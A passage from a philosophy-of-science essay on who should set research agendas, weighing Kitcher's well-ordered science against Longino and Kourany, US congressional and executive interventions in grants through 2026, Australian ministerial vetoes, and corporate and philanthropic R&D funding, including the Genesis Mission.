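The committee recommended creating a new institute with at least $4 billion over its first five years and a separate research fund with $11.4 billion over the same period. In February 2026, Congress gave the existing office $106 million, according to WFRC (2026), a coalition that lobbies for women's health research. That was $30 million more than the year before but only about 0.2% of the NIH budget. The office mainly coordinates other institutes' work, so its budget is a poor measure of funding for the whole field. For 2027, WFRC asked for $336 million, including money to start a new research fund. *A Déjà Vu Moment for Women's Health Research* (Palosky, 2026) summarises a column in which the health policy researcher Alina Salganicoff finds that earlier administrations' efforts also fell short of their promise.

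### Needs that lose the vote or never come up

Women are about half the electorate, so a hostile majority can't be the whole explanation. Smaller groups are in greater danger of being outvoted, and Kitcher's fallback rules allow this. Suppose five of 100 deliberators have a painful disease. The other 95 think it fair to give the disease one point out of 100 on the collective wish list, while the five would accept no fewer than ten. No list is acceptable to everyone, so the group votes and the 95 win. They need not be selfish to vote this way, since they may sincerely believe that one point is fair because they have never felt the pain.

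A vote can also miss a need because people sometimes stop wanting what they don't expect to get. Philosophers call the resulting wishes adapted preferences. A woman whose doctors have told her since her teens that her pain is normal may give up hope of treatment and stop mentioning it. In Kitcher's example of the contraceptive pill, the women still want a pill for men, so a survey could detect their preference, but it would find no demand for treatment from a woman who had given up hope of it.

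Tutoring would help her if she had given up because she wrongly believed that nothing could be done. But Kitcher's deliberators consider how research bears on goals they already have. If living without pain is no longer one of her goals, she may learn all about endometriosis and still see no reason to give weight to research on it. The exchange with other deliberators is more promising, because hearing another woman describe the same pain as an illness might change what she thinks she can ask for.

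The idea of adapted preferences is also open to abuse. Some deaf people don't want research on curing deafness, and an official who dismissed their view as resignation would be replacing their wishes with the official's own. It would be fairer to see whether people change their minds after learning about the alternatives and talking freely with others in the same position, and if they don't, the official should accept their preference as genuine.

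### Longino on criticism and hidden assumptions

Tutors can pass on errors their whole field shares. The National Academies report that research on human health has concentrated on the adult male body. A tutor trained in that tradition could in good faith draw a significance graph of heart disease that omitted the question of why women do worse after a heart attack. The deliberators could not then weigh that question, because nobody had shown it to them.

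The philosopher Helen Longino, who reviewed Kitcher's 2001 book, has a theory of how scientists can expose such assumptions. Evidence alone doesn't determine which hypothesis to accept, so scientists rely on background assumptions to connect the two. When everyone in a field makes the same assumption, nobody notices it. Longino therefore thinks objectivity comes from a community whose members criticise one another from different points of view, and she doesn't expect individual scientists to rid themselves of values.

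King and colleagues set out Longino's four conditions for effective criticism. There must be recognised places to criticise evidence, methods and assumptions. The community must respond to criticism by changing its beliefs over time, which Longino calls uptake. Its members need public standards that show which criticisms are relevant, though they can criticise the standards too. They also need "tempered equality" of intellectual authority, so that arguments succeed because they are persuasive and not because the speaker is rich or powerful. This doesn't mean that everyone has equal authority on every subject regardless of training. Longino explains in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* that the purpose is to stop any set of assumptions from dominating merely because it is common or invisible.

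Longino's theory is about how communities justify claims to knowledge, while Kitcher's ideal is about what they should investigate. But the choice of what to investigate also depends on claims that people can criticise, such as the claim that results from studies of men also hold for women. If a field's critics all come from similar backgrounds, they are likely to miss the same questions.

The theory also affects who should sit on a panel that sets priorities. Longino notes that political equality requires only that each perspective have an equal chance of inclusion, whereas effective criticism requires every relevant perspective to be present. Choosing citizens by lot meets only the first requirement. If a condition affects 1% of the population, about 37% of randomly chosen panels of 100 people will include nobody who has it (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Organisers who followed Longino would deliberately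 recruit some patients.

Patients on a panel also need some influence. Irzık and Kurtulmus note that several Black medical professionals took part in the Tuskegee syphilis study but had very little power, at a time when the American Medical Association excluded Black doctors. They recommend drawing scientists and tutors from different social groups and making sure these people can influence their disciplines.

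The range of people asking questions can also shrink. CIDRAP's *Women, early-career investigators hit hardest by 2025 NIH grant cuts* (2026) reports a study that found 2,291 terminated NIH grants, with women and early-career researchers disproportionately affected. Women scientists work on every subject, so the figure doesn't show how much women's health research was lost. But some cuts affected topics that already had few defenders. In The 19th's *What happens to health research when 'women' and 'diversity' are banned words?* (2025), a doctoral student at Columbia describes losing the fellowship that helped pay for a study of uterine fibroids.

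### Kitcher's admission about conservatism

Kitcher shares much of this concern. In *Organizing Inquiry*, he discusses the complaint that science neglects the needs of women, children, minorities and people in developing countries, and calls such systematic neglect "the problem of inadequate representation". But he warns that a group's absence from decisions does not prove that research neglects its interests.

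The record at NIH is not evidence against Kitcher's ideal, because ideal deliberators did not set NIH's budget. Ideal deliberation would end the neglect caused by a group's absence, since the deliberators represent everyone in the society. Groups would also be outvoted less often, because deliberators revise their wishes in light of one another's needs. Adapted preferences and shared assumptions are harder to remove. Considerate people can respond to a need that someone describes, but they may never learn of one that the sufferer considers normal and the tutors have not studied.

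Kitcher admits part of the difficulty when he identifies a "danger of conservativism", in which research that follows a society's existing values never exposes its prejudices. He also points out that whims and irrational desires would not control science, because deliberators reflect on their preferences. But a prejudice that everyone shares can survive reflection, so a society could meet Kitcher's standard without ever discovering its mistake.

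He could reduce the danger by adding Longino's conditions to the tutoring. Before the deliberators weighed any outcomes, critics from outside each field would question its significance graph, asking, for instance, which patients its trials had left out. This would improve the procedure without fixing its result in advance, but it would still depend on finding critics who did not share the prejudice.

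Kitcher's 2011 version comes closer to Kourany's ideal. Its participants are committed to equal opportunity for everyone, so they could hardly dismiss women's pain. But this protection comes from a moral commitment as well as a fair discussion, which is much of what Kourany wanted.

### Who decides which values are sound

Kourany's ideal requires someone to decide which values are sound, but people disagree about many of them, including the moral status of embryos and animals. According to Brown, she answers that society has a definite say and that the values should meet society's needs. She accepts that people disagree but thinks they agree on a good deal, especially about actual cases. For basic feminist values, she cites statements by the United Nations and the World Health Organization.

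Kourany also wants scientific societies to adopt detailed ethics codes that bind their members. Scientists would contribute inside knowledge of their fields, while sociologists and economists would explain how those fields work. The people affected and advocacy groups would describe their concerns. Philosophers of science would have a special role in the moral reasoning. Forge supports her aims but doubts that most philosophers of science know enough moral philosophy for this role.

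Brown objects that Kourany doesn't say how the contributors should settle their disagreements. A code is also too general to decide particular cases, so scientists would still have to make value judgements during their research. Both objections apply to research agendas. If people agree that women matter as much as men, they can't ignore endometriosis on the grounds that its patients are women. But their agreement doesn't determine whether endometriosis should receive more money than heart disease in women, or whether either should come before research on dementia.

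Choosing among those still requires a procedure, and Brown lists Kitcher's ideal deliberators as one option. Kourany could accept a similar procedure for contested choices and use widely shared values to limit what it may decide. The moral limits in Kitcher's procedure restrict only how scientists carry out research. They would stop a harmful experiment on women but would not require anyone to study a disease that women have. Kourany's ideal would add such a duty.

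Longino recommends handling disagreement by including as many viewpoints as possible. Brown notes that, if Kourany's analysis is right, this would admit unreasonable values along with reasonable ones. Longino has a partial defence, because her conditions require people to take criticism seriously. She argues that creationists' claims don't count as scientific knowledge because creationists protect their central beliefs from criticism. The same reasoning would exclude a sexist who refused to answer objections, but one who answered every objection and remained a sexist would be harder to exclude.

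Kourany's ideal also risks being conservative. If philosophers or professional societies settle the values before research begins, Brown sees no clear way for the research to correct them. A medical society's code from 1950 would probably have contained assumptions about women that its members now reject. Brown would let scientists revise their values as well as their theories when the two conflict. For example, a code that gave menopause low priority ought to change if researchers found that menopause did more lasting harm to women's health than the code's writers had assumed.

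## Elected politicians and research grants

Voters in most democracies already elect people to settle disputes about values. Legislators and presidents set taxes and decide when to go to war, so it seems natural for them to decide which research deserves public money too. They are also the only democratic control over research that works on a large scale, since Kitcher's ideal deliberators don't exist and mini-publics rarely control a budget. If elected politicians usually made the choices that informed and considerate citizens would make, a society would hardly need another way to approximate well-ordered science.

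American politicians offer a long record to test this, because they have intervened in individual grants and whole fields for more than fifty years.

### The Golden Fleece awards

In March 1975, Senator William Proxmire, a Democrat from Wisconsin, gave the National Science Foundation (NSF) the first of his Golden Fleece awards for wasteful spending. The agency had paid $84,000 for a study of why people fall in love. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Golden Fleece Award* quotes him as saying that a single striking case discourages waste better than a general complaint. He had made 168 awards by the end of 1988, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Most were for financial mismanagement or pet construction projects. But the few that went to behavioural research got the most sensational press coverage, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *All That's Gold Does Not Glitter*.

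Proxmire objected to the love study on the public's behalf, saying that "200 million other Americans want to leave some things in life a mystery". He had not asked them, and they had not heard what the psychologists hoped to learn. Even if he guessed their wishes correctly, his award met only the standard of vulgar democracy.

His next target was research by the psychologist Ronald Hutchinson on why monkeys clench their jaws. NASA and the Navy had helped pay for it because they wanted an objective measure of aggression. The agencies hoped to reduce the strain on crews who live in cramped quarters for long periods in space or under the sea. Proxmire told the Senate that the work was transparently worthless. Irion reports in *What Proxmire's Golden Fleece Did For--And To--Science* that Hutchinson's funders withdrew one after another over the next two years.

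Hutchinson sued for $8 million. In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), the Supreme Court ruled that he was not a public figure, which made libel easier to prove. It also ruled that the Constitution's protection for speeches in Congress did not cover a senator's newsletters and press releases. Hutchinson never collected the $8 million, and his funding continued to suffer. The case made Proxmire more careful about what he said, but it placed no duty on agencies to examine a project's merits before dropping it.

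Proxmire and his staff rarely asked researchers to explain their work. In one case, a short conversation beforehand would have prevented a public dispute. Proxmire mocked Robert Baron for studying how "scantily clad" women affected male drivers in Chicago. Baron told reporters that the research was about heat and aggression and that the part Proxmire mocked had cost taxpayers nothing. The press turned against Proxmire, who quickly backed off.

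In reply, Representative Jim Cooper of Tennessee created the Golden Goose Award for useful research that sounded odd. The Association of American Universities' *The Golden Goose Award* says Proxmire's awards reflected a fundamental misunderstanding of how science works. Cooper's prize corrects the impression that a silly title means a useless project, but like Proxmire's awards, it relies on memorable cases.

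Other politicians went beyond ridicule and tried to block funding. In 2003, Representative Patrick Toomey proposed removing the funding for four NIH grants on sex-related topics, and the House narrowly rejected his amendment. The House later passed several similar amendments, but none had become law when the Association for Psychological Science described them. Representative David Obey, who opposed Toomey, said that Congress had "no business making political judgments about those kinds of issues". His claim is too sweeping if it applies to whole fields, because Congress makes a political judgement whenever it decides how much to spend on health and defence. It is more convincing about individual grants, which few legislators have time to study.

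### Limits written into law

Congress has sometimes restricted a whole category of research. In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Senator Mike Mansfield thought the armed forces had become too important a funder of university science. His amendment to the military spending law barred the Defense Department from funding research without a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function". He wanted civilian agencies to support the rest. The department judged that most of its projects met this requirement, and NSF took over some of those that did not. A year later Congress relaxed the requirement, so that a project needed only a potential relationship to a military function, as judged by the Secretary of Defense.

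Mansfield was right to ask the legislature who should pay for basic research and for what purpose. Legislators don't need scientific training to have a view on whether the military should choose academic projects. But his test was poor, because an already apparent link is a weak guide to eventual usefulness. The Project Hindsight researchers had found that some undirected research took twenty years or more to be used in a weapon. The amendment could also have reduced the total amount of basic research if Congress had not given civilian agencies enough money to replace what the military dropped.

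The 2013 restriction was narrower. Senator Tom Coburn, an Oklahoma Republican and physician, added a clause to that year's spending law that barred NSF from funding political science projects unless its director certified them as promoting national security or the country's economic interests. The political science programme cost roughly $10 million a year, out of an agency budget of about $7 billion. NSF cancelled its next call for proposals in the field, and the restriction lapsed in January 2014.

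Coburn argued that studies of presidential power or of attitudes to the Senate's rules were unlikely to save lives, and he wanted the money to go to more urgent science instead. Ideal deliberators might have agreed with him. But the Senate adopted the clause by voice vote during a budget debate, without assessing what the political scientists were likely to discover or what other scientists could achieve with $10 million. Senators also had a personal stake, because political scientists study them. Kitcher disqualifies experts who stand to gain from a project, and the same reasoning should apply to politicians who might prefer not to be studied.

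### The grant terminations of 2025

In January 2025, President Donald Trump signed executive orders telling agencies to end grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and other subjects his administration opposed. Agencies then began cancelling projects that had passed peer review. NIH ended more than 4,000 clinical trials, training programmes and research projects, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which 17 researchers filed as a class action. Other counts are lower, since totals vary with what people count and when.

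The researchers allege that NIH leaders and staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting office, found the projects by searching for words related to DEI and gender identity. They say officials later added topics such as vaccine hesitancy and the effects of climate change on health. In a related case, the government replied that it had ended grants that no longer fitted its priorities. Both accounts could be true, because an agency can use a word search to look for projects outside its priorities. But officials can't use such a search to estimate what a project might discover or how many people it might help.

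Sixteen states and a separate group of plaintiffs that included the American Public Health Association challenged the NIH cuts in Massachusetts. In June 2025, Judge William Young called the government's directives "arbitrary and capricious" and ordered NIH to restore funding for some grants (Waldman, 2025, *Federal Judge Deems Trump Administration's Termination of NIH Grants Illegal*).

The Supreme Court largely reversed the practical effect on 21 August 2025 by letting NIH terminate more than a thousand grants while the case continued, according to Manatt's *Supreme Court Allows NIH Grant Terminations* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Lets US Cut Millions in NIH Grants* reports that the government valued the grants at $783 million, a figure the challengers called made up. The grants' subjects included HIV and Covid-19 as well as DEI and gender identity, according to the University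 of Washington's *Supreme Court Rules on NIH Grant Cancellation* (2025).

The vote was five to four. SCOTUSblog's *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* (2025) records that four justices would have granted the government's whole request and four would have refused all of it, which left Justice Amy Coney Barrett to decide each part. The majority held that disputes over terminated grants belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the government. The Court left in force Young's ruling against the policies behind the terminations, according to Mealey's *Split High Court Stays District Court Vacatur Of Health Research Grant Terminations* (2025). Researchers could therefore win their challenge to the policies and still have to go to another court for their money.

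University of California researchers had more success in court. In June 2025, Judge Rita Lin ordered NSF and two other agencies to restore grants they had ended by form letter. An appeals court ruled in May 2026 that the agencies had probably violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by ending grants because of the viewpoints they seemed to express. On 16 November 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal, according to The Dispute Index's *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts* (2026). The lawsuit continues.

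Reports differ on how much money this protected. LAist's *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's effort to impose DEI policies* (2026) puts the restored grants at roughly $1 billion, while Daily Bruin's *Supreme Court will not hear Trump administration's appeal regarding UC grant suspension* (2026) gives $150 million. The figures may cover different sets of grants, since the researchers had settled their claims against one of the three agencies before the appeal reached the Supreme Court.

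These judges considered whether officials had followed the law and did not have to decide whether the research was a good use of money. Officials can lawfully fund a foolish project or end a valuable one. The restoration of the grants is therefore no evidence that ideal deliberators would have funded them, but the rulings show that judges found serious faults in how the agencies made their decisions.

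The 17 researchers say NIH has since begun to screen grants and applications for 235 terms, including "equity", "diverse" and "climate change", and requires applicants to remove them. One plaintiff, the surgeon Arghavan Salles, had lost a grant for research on preventing sexual harassment. To avoid the screen in a new application, Salles described more than 15 years of work on harassment and gender equity without using the words "gender", "equity" or "sexual". If the allegation is correct, reviewers now receive less accurate descriptions of the work they are judging.

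### Political appointees and peer review

Trump extended political control to future grants in an executive order of August 2025, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (Federal Register 2025). Each agency must appoint a senior official, usually a political appointee, to organise a review of new calls for proposals and of competitive grants. Appointees must use their "independent judgment" and may not routinely defer to anyone else's recommendations. Grants must, where applicable, "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities". Peer review can continue, but only as advice.

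In May 2026, the White House budget office proposed to turn these principles into binding regulations for dozens of agencies. Competitive grants, only some of which fund research, average about $200 billion a year, according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) notes that the rule would also let agencies end a grant whenever they judged this to be in their own interest.

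Defenders of these changes start from the sound principle that whoever spends public money should answer to the public. Voters can remove a president but not a peer-review panel. The panels also consist largely of scientists from the fields that receive the money, as Lewontin complained long before 2025. Jonathan Butcher of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told Roll Call that peer review was "deeply in need of reform" and that it was valid to make it consistent with the administration's priorities. Even Judge Young, quoted by SCOTUSblog, accepted that a new administration may make "unpopular or unwise changes". The 17 researchers also concede that the government may set priorities and choose among competing proposals.

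The defenders add that agencies had already politicised research. The Office of Management and Budget's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) cites a 2024 Senate committee report, according to which the share of new NSF grants devoted to DEI and "other far-left perspectives" rose from 0.29% in 2021 to 27% in 2024. Voters would have good reason to object if science had changed direction that sharply without a public decision, but the figure depends heavily on how the investigators classified grants. Congress had told NSF to consider whether projects would help more women and minorities enter science, so a physics grant might mention diversity only because earlier elected politicians had asked for it.

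Parts of the August order would also suit Kitcher. It calls for announcements in plain language, grants to a broader range of institutions, and a mix of research with immediate results and research that might produce a breakthrough later.

Critics reply that the president is not the only elected authority. Senate Democrats accused the budget office of replacing Congress's role in directing spending with the president's preferences. Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, also wrote that the rule would conflict with Congress's control over funding. Appealing to the voters can't settle this dispute, because the same voters elected both sides.

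They also worry about competence. The order requires at least one expert in the field to review each research proposal, but an appointee can overrule that expert on any ground. Under Kitcher's division of labour, a representative of the public could say that a disease matters less than reviewers assume, but would have no authority to say that an experiment will fail. The order doesn't separate these two judgements. Seger (2025), in *White House Issues Executive Order on Oversight of Federal Grants*, a bulletin from a federation of biology societies, calls the order an attempt to subvert peer review. According to Government Executive (2025), federal grant staff expected more bureaucracy as well as political interference.

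The proposed rule might also harm international projects, because it would restrict collaboration. Song (2026), in *How Trump's "America First" Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out*, reports that a physicist who helped discover the Higgs boson believes the rule would have stifled that work. The physicist has an interest in the outcome, but the Higgs search did depend on thousands of scientists from many countries.

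The budget office received 496,769 public comments on its proposal. Tech Policy Press, a non-profit organisation, used AI to analyse 51,000 of them and found that 94% opposed the proposal. This is good evidence of strong opposition among commenters but poor evidence of what Americans in general think, because the commenters were not a random sample and advocacy groups had organised many of the objectors. A deliberative poll would have been more informative.

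The budget office aimed to finish the rule by October 2026, but it was still a proposal on 7 December, when *Proposed OMB rule would upend scientific research, experts say* (McLean, 2026) described continuing objections. NSF planned to adopt some of the changes early but dropped the plan in November (van Deelen, 2026, *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*). A Massachusetts judge held that the administration can't rely on a change of policy to rewrite the terms of a grant it has already awarded and then cancel it (Law360, *Judge Says OMB Can't Change Grant Terms After Award*).

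### Democratic authority and good deliberation

The table compares each American intervention with four parts of Kitcher's procedure.

| Intervention | Learned about the research | Heard those affected | Used expert forecasts | Compared alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Fleece awards | Rarely | Mostly afterwards, through the press | No | No |
| Mansfield Amendment | In general terms | Some, through Congress | No, it required a visible military link | Partly, by comparing military and civilian funders |
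| 2013 political science limit | Little | Little | No | Roughly, against more urgent science |
| 2025 terminations | Little, if word searches selected them | Mostly afterwards, in court | Earlier peer reviews existed but did not decide | No public ranking |
| August 2025 order | At least one expert reviews each research proposal | No requirement | As advice only | Against the president's priorities |

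Politicians and their officials have done worst at comparing a grant with other uses of the same money. Proxmire asked whether a study sounded wasteful, and the officials who ended grants in 2025 asked whether it fitted the new priorities. Kitcher's arbitrator would ask what else the money could achieve. This question is especially important when an agency stops a project partway through. Suppose researchers have spent $3 million on a $5 million clinical trial. Finishing it would cost $2 million, while a new trial with the same prospects would cost $5 million. Finishing the old trial is the better use of money unless, under the new priorities, its result is worth less than two fifths as much as the new trial's. Cancelling a trial also wastes the effort of patients who accepted some risk to take part, as the head of the advocacy group Research!America told Roll Call.

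The 2013 restriction is the clearest case of democratic authority without good deliberation. Both houses of Congress passed it and the president signed it, so it needed no court ruling to be valid, yet hardly anyone involved had examined the research. A well-run mini-public, by contrast, might think carefully about political science and cancer research but have no right to move money between them. Keren's distinction between having the right to decide and deciding well therefore applies to real politicians as much as to imagined deliberators. Someone can accept that Coburn's clause was legitimate and still think that informed citizens would have rejected it.

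Judges disagreed about whether the agencies had acted lawfully in terminating grants in 2025, and about which court should decide. Even if the government had won every case, the deliberation behind the terminations would still have been weak. Voters chose Trump, but the election covered research along with taxes, immigration and many other issues, so the result is almost no evidence of how much they value a particular trial. People abroad had no vote, although withdrawing American money would widen the gap between research and disease burden worldwide.

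Congress's handling of women's health research suggests that elected politicians deliberate better when they consider a whole field before setting its budget than when they react to a list of grants. Congress requested the National Academies' review of that research, so it knew what the experts thought was missing, even though it then provided far less money than they recommended.

### Ministers' vetoes in Australia

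Australia moved in the opposite direction from the United States. Its education minister used to approve each grant that the Australian Research Council recommended after peer review. In 2017 and 2018, the minister, Simon Birmingham, refused 11 humanities grants worth A$4.2 million. The public learned of this only when a senator asked about it in October 2018. Birmingham defended the decision by saying that most taxpayers would prefer to fund other research than, for example, a project on art from the Strait of Gibraltar. On Christmas Eve 2021, another minister, Stuart Robert, refused six more grants, including one for a study of students' climate protests. He said that the six projects did not offer value for money or serve the national interest.

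After an independent review, Parliament changed the law in 2024 so that a board, instead of the minister, approves most of the council's grants. The minister can intervene only for reasons of security, defence or international relations. The government still decides how much money the council receives.

The reform protects researchers from a veto by someone who may know little about their work, which moves Australia from what Kitcher calls external elitism towards internal elitism. The reform does less for the taxpayers Birmingham claimed to speak for. He may have been right that many of them would rather fund something else, but nobody had told them what the projects were for or asked them to compare the alternatives, and the new law does not require anyone to do so.

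## Companies and private donors as agenda-setters

Most American research money comes from businesses rather than public grants. The United States spent about $993 billion on research and development (R&D) in 2024, according to the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026), and businesses provided three quarters of it. They spent 99% of that money within the business sector.

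| Source of money, 2024 | All R&D | Basic research | R&D at universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 75% | 34% | 5% |
| Federal government | 19% | 40% | 55% |
| Everyone else | 6% | 26% | 40% |

The overall figure exaggerates how many scientific questions companies choose. Two thirds of American R&D is experimental development, the work of turning existing knowledge into products, and businesses do 91% of it. Only 6% of the R&D businesses do is basic research. Even so, they now pay for a third of the country's basic research, not far behind the government.

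The US government used to spend more on R&D than companies did. Federal R&D funding peaked at 1.86% of GDP in 1964, when business funding was below 1%, according to *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026), a report from NCSES, the government's science statistics office. By 2024, federal funding had fallen to 0.63% of GDP and business funding had reached 2.54%. Companies' role has also grown across the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, where they carried out 73% of R&D in 2024, up from 67% in 2010 (OECD, 2026).

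Donors spend far less on research than companies do, but they spend it where scientists have more freedom to choose questions. The Science Philanthropy Alliance's *Science Philanthropy Indicators Report 2026* (2026) estimates that philanthropy paid for $27 billion of basic and applied research at American universities and non-profit institutes in 2024, or 21% of the total. The alliance represents funders and counts generously. The National Science Board attributes only 6% of university R&D funding to non-profit organisations, but it counts universities' own money separately, some of which comes from past gifts.

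### How ownership shapes questions

Patents reward research that ends in something a company can sell and others can't copy. A new drug and an exercise programme might prevent equally many heart attacks, but a patent lets a company charge well above cost for the drug, while anyone could use the programme once a trial had shown that it worked. The company will therefore pay to test the drug and leave the programme to someone else. For the same reason, companies have little incentive to test whether a cheap drug whose patent has expired treats a second disease. They also have little reason to find out whether their own products do harm.

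Companies pay for only 5% of university research, so they can't have bought most of the academic agenda, but they can influence it in other ways. Since the Bayh–Dole Act of 1980, American universities have been able to own and license inventions made with federal money, which gives them their own reason to prefer saleable results. Companies can also offer academics data or equipment that no grant would cover, and they will naturally do so for projects they like.

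This kind of influence is strongest where research needs expensive computing. American businesses spent $65 billion on AI research in 2023, about eight times what the National Science Foundation (NSF) spends on R&D across all fields. A university group that wants to study the largest AI models usually needs a company's permission or its machines. The company can then decide which questions outside researchers get to answer, even if it awards no grants.

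### Fernández Pinto's objection

Fernández Pinto (2015), in *Commercialization and the Limits of Well-Ordered Science*, argues that Kitcher's ideal cannot guide policy under these conditions. She argues that its limitations all stem from Kitcher not taking enough account of how the organisation of science had changed in recent decades. Larroulet Philippi reads her argument as a more detailed version of Longino's complaint that the ideal is too remote from existing science to guide it.

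Kitcher's arbitrator divides a single research budget, but no country has one. Suppose a country spends $100 billion on research in roughly American proportions, with $75 billion from companies, $19 billion from the government and $6 billion from others. Its ideal deliberators would spend $20 billion on infectious disease and $15 billion on preventing illness, but companies and donors spend only $4 billion on the first and $2 billion on the second. The gaps add up to $29 billion. The government couldn't close them even with its whole research budget, and trying would leave nothing for other fields, such as astronomy. Government grants also couldn't reduce spending in fields where companies spend more than the deliberators would want.

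Because Kitcher separates an ideal from the means of reaching it, people can still use his ideal as a standard for judging that private research neglects prevention. But he also wanted people to be able to imagine a path towards the ideal, and this makes Fernández Pinto's objection serious. When shareholders decide what to research, that path depends on patents, taxes and regulation, and the imagined discussion includes no advice on any of these. For medicine, at least, Kitcher and Reiss had sketched such a path in 2009, with shorter patents and a global institute for diseases of the poor.

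### Redirecting companies

Governments can fill some of the gaps that companies leave, most clearly by funding basic research. But across the OECD, government research budgets fell by 4.1% in real terms in 2024. Budgets for energy and the environment fell by 8%, while those for defence grew.

They can also change what companies find profitable. The philosopher Thomas Pogge has proposed a public fund that would pay drug companies according to the health gains their products achieve. If the fund held $6 billion, and a malaria drug saved twice as many DALYs as a diabetes drug, the makers would receive $4 billion and $2 billion, however poor the malaria patients were. This prize would move money in the direction Kitcher wants without telling any company what to study. But somebody would have to measure the gains, and companies would favour diseases where gains are easy to prove.

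Regulation already forces companies to investigate questions they might prefer to ignore. A company can't sell a new drug until it has tested whether the drug is safe. American law also offers up to six extra months of market protection to companies that test certain drugs in children, whom they had often left out because they expected few sales.

Reiss (2010), in *In favour of a millian proposal to reform biomedical research*, criticises earlier plans by Pogge, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and the philosopher James Robert Brown, and proposes a four-part alternative. It would change intellectual property rules, set up independent clinical research, align innovators' interests with those of patients, and add further regulation. The first two parts build on Reiss's earlier plan with Kitcher.

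Independent trials would improve the research agenda more than it might seem, because whoever runs a trial chooses what it tests. A company that designs its own trial can compare its drug with a placebo, which tests whether the drug is better than nothing. Patients and insurers would rather know whether it is better than the cheap drug they already use.

Even if reform succeeded completely in medicine, most private research would stay the same. Chemical manufacturers, mainly drug companies, did 19% of American business R&D in 2023, while the information industry, which includes software, did 27%. The information industry relies less on patents and can sell most of its products without a regulator's approval, so Reiss's first two reforms would affect it much less.

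### Whether owners may spend as they like

Companies and donors can answer all of this by saying that the money is theirs. Keren's example of private property partly supports them.

But taxpayers fund part of companies' research. Government support for business R&D, through tax relief and direct funding, came to 0.26% of GDP in 2024, about an eighth of the roughly 2% of GDP spent on business R&D. Tax relief now makes up 60% of this support, up from 28% in 2004, according to the OECD's *Government support for business R&D approaches record highs* (2026). Unlike a grant, tax relief usually goes to any qualifying research, whatever its subject, so a growing share of public support goes to research whose questions the public did not choose.

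Donors often get public support through tax deductions. If someone who pays tax at 37% deducts a gift of $10 million, the government loses $3.7 million in revenue, and the donor alone decides which disease research or telescope the whole gift pays for. Companies also depend on patents, monopolies that the state creates and enforces, and on publicly funded science, such as the NIH research behind new drugs.

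These facts justify attaching conditions to public help, but not directing the other seven eighths. A legislature could offer more tax relief for research on prevention than for research on baldness, or shorten patents, without taking anything that belonged to the companies. Leaving private funders some freedom also has practical benefits. If every funder had to follow one list of priorities, a mistake in the list would affect all research at once, and researchers whose peers rejected their approach, like some in Project Hindsight, would have no other source of funding.

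The property argument is weakest when one owner controls something that everyone in a field needs. A millionaire who funds research on baldness leaves other people free to study malaria, but a company that owns the only suitable data or computers can refuse access and so prevent a study that someone else is willing to fund.

### The Genesis Mission

Governments have begun to build such facilities jointly with companies. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to double American scientific productivity within a decade. The Department of Energy leads the mission and is creating an AI platform that links supercomputers, the national laboratories and private partners. TechWerx administers a public-private consortium that brings the partners together, according to NEI Magazine.

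The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* lists 26 priorities, eight of which concern nuclear weapons and nuclear security. Others include cheaper reactors, fusion, critical minerals, quantum computing, the electricity grid, and the recovery of oil, gas and geothermal heat. One covers the basic laws of physics, including the nature of dark matter. Another, on data centres, begins with the need to win "the AI race", which the companies in the partnership presumably also want to win.

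For each challenge, the department explains the problem, what AI could contribute, why its laboratories are suited to the work and how the nation would benefit. This is part of what a tutor would tell Kitcher's deliberators. But the department doesn't compare one challenge's benefits with another's, or with those of a question it left out, and it describes them almost entirely as benefits to Americans.

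In March 2026 the Department of Energy invited proposals for $293 million in funding (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission*, 2026). By October it had chosen 297 projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*). That month's announcements included $159 million for larger, second-phase projects and $96 million for early-career researchers (Graham, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, 2026).

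In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026), a computer scientist at the French research institute Inria, argues that the mission threatens scientists' control of their questions. He starts from an idea close to Polanyi's, that researchers who follow their own curiosity make discoveries no planner would have put on a roadmap. An infrastructure on the scale of Genesis comes instead from a few political and industrial decisions. Jeannot thinks its influence will spread without any ban on other topics, because research outside its agenda will be slower, less visible and harder to fund. The machines will also outlast the government that chose their purposes. Private partners have an interest in questions that computers can handle and that lead to products.

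His main example is climate science, which he says the mission deliberately leaves out. No challenge on the official list mentions climate change, but the omission is less complete than he suggests. One challenge covers cloud physics and the water cycle and would use the department's model of the Earth system, and progress on reactors or fusion could reduce emissions. Still, the list doesn't include understanding or limiting climate change as an aim, so a researcher could do related work only by presenting it as a way to predict water supplies for the energy industry.

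Jeannot puts the cost of the Genesis Mission at tens of billions of dollars, which may include the laboratories and computers that its platform connects, and names Nvidia and OpenAI as partners. The grants announced so far are much smaller. The $293 million call was under 2% of what the department committed to R&D in 2024. The grant programme is too small to set the agenda for American science, though it could if it drew money from other programmes. Darío Gil, who runs the mission, has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to it (Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

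Public ownership gives citizens some protection. Voters can replace the government, Congress can refuse the money, and anyone can read the list of priorities and object to it. Citizens have none of these protections when a company uses its own computers.

### OpenAI and the Navier–Stokes problem

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the most famous problems in mathematics, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Its computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that month, in *Why would you ruin your career?*, that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, that is about a century of continuous work by one agent.

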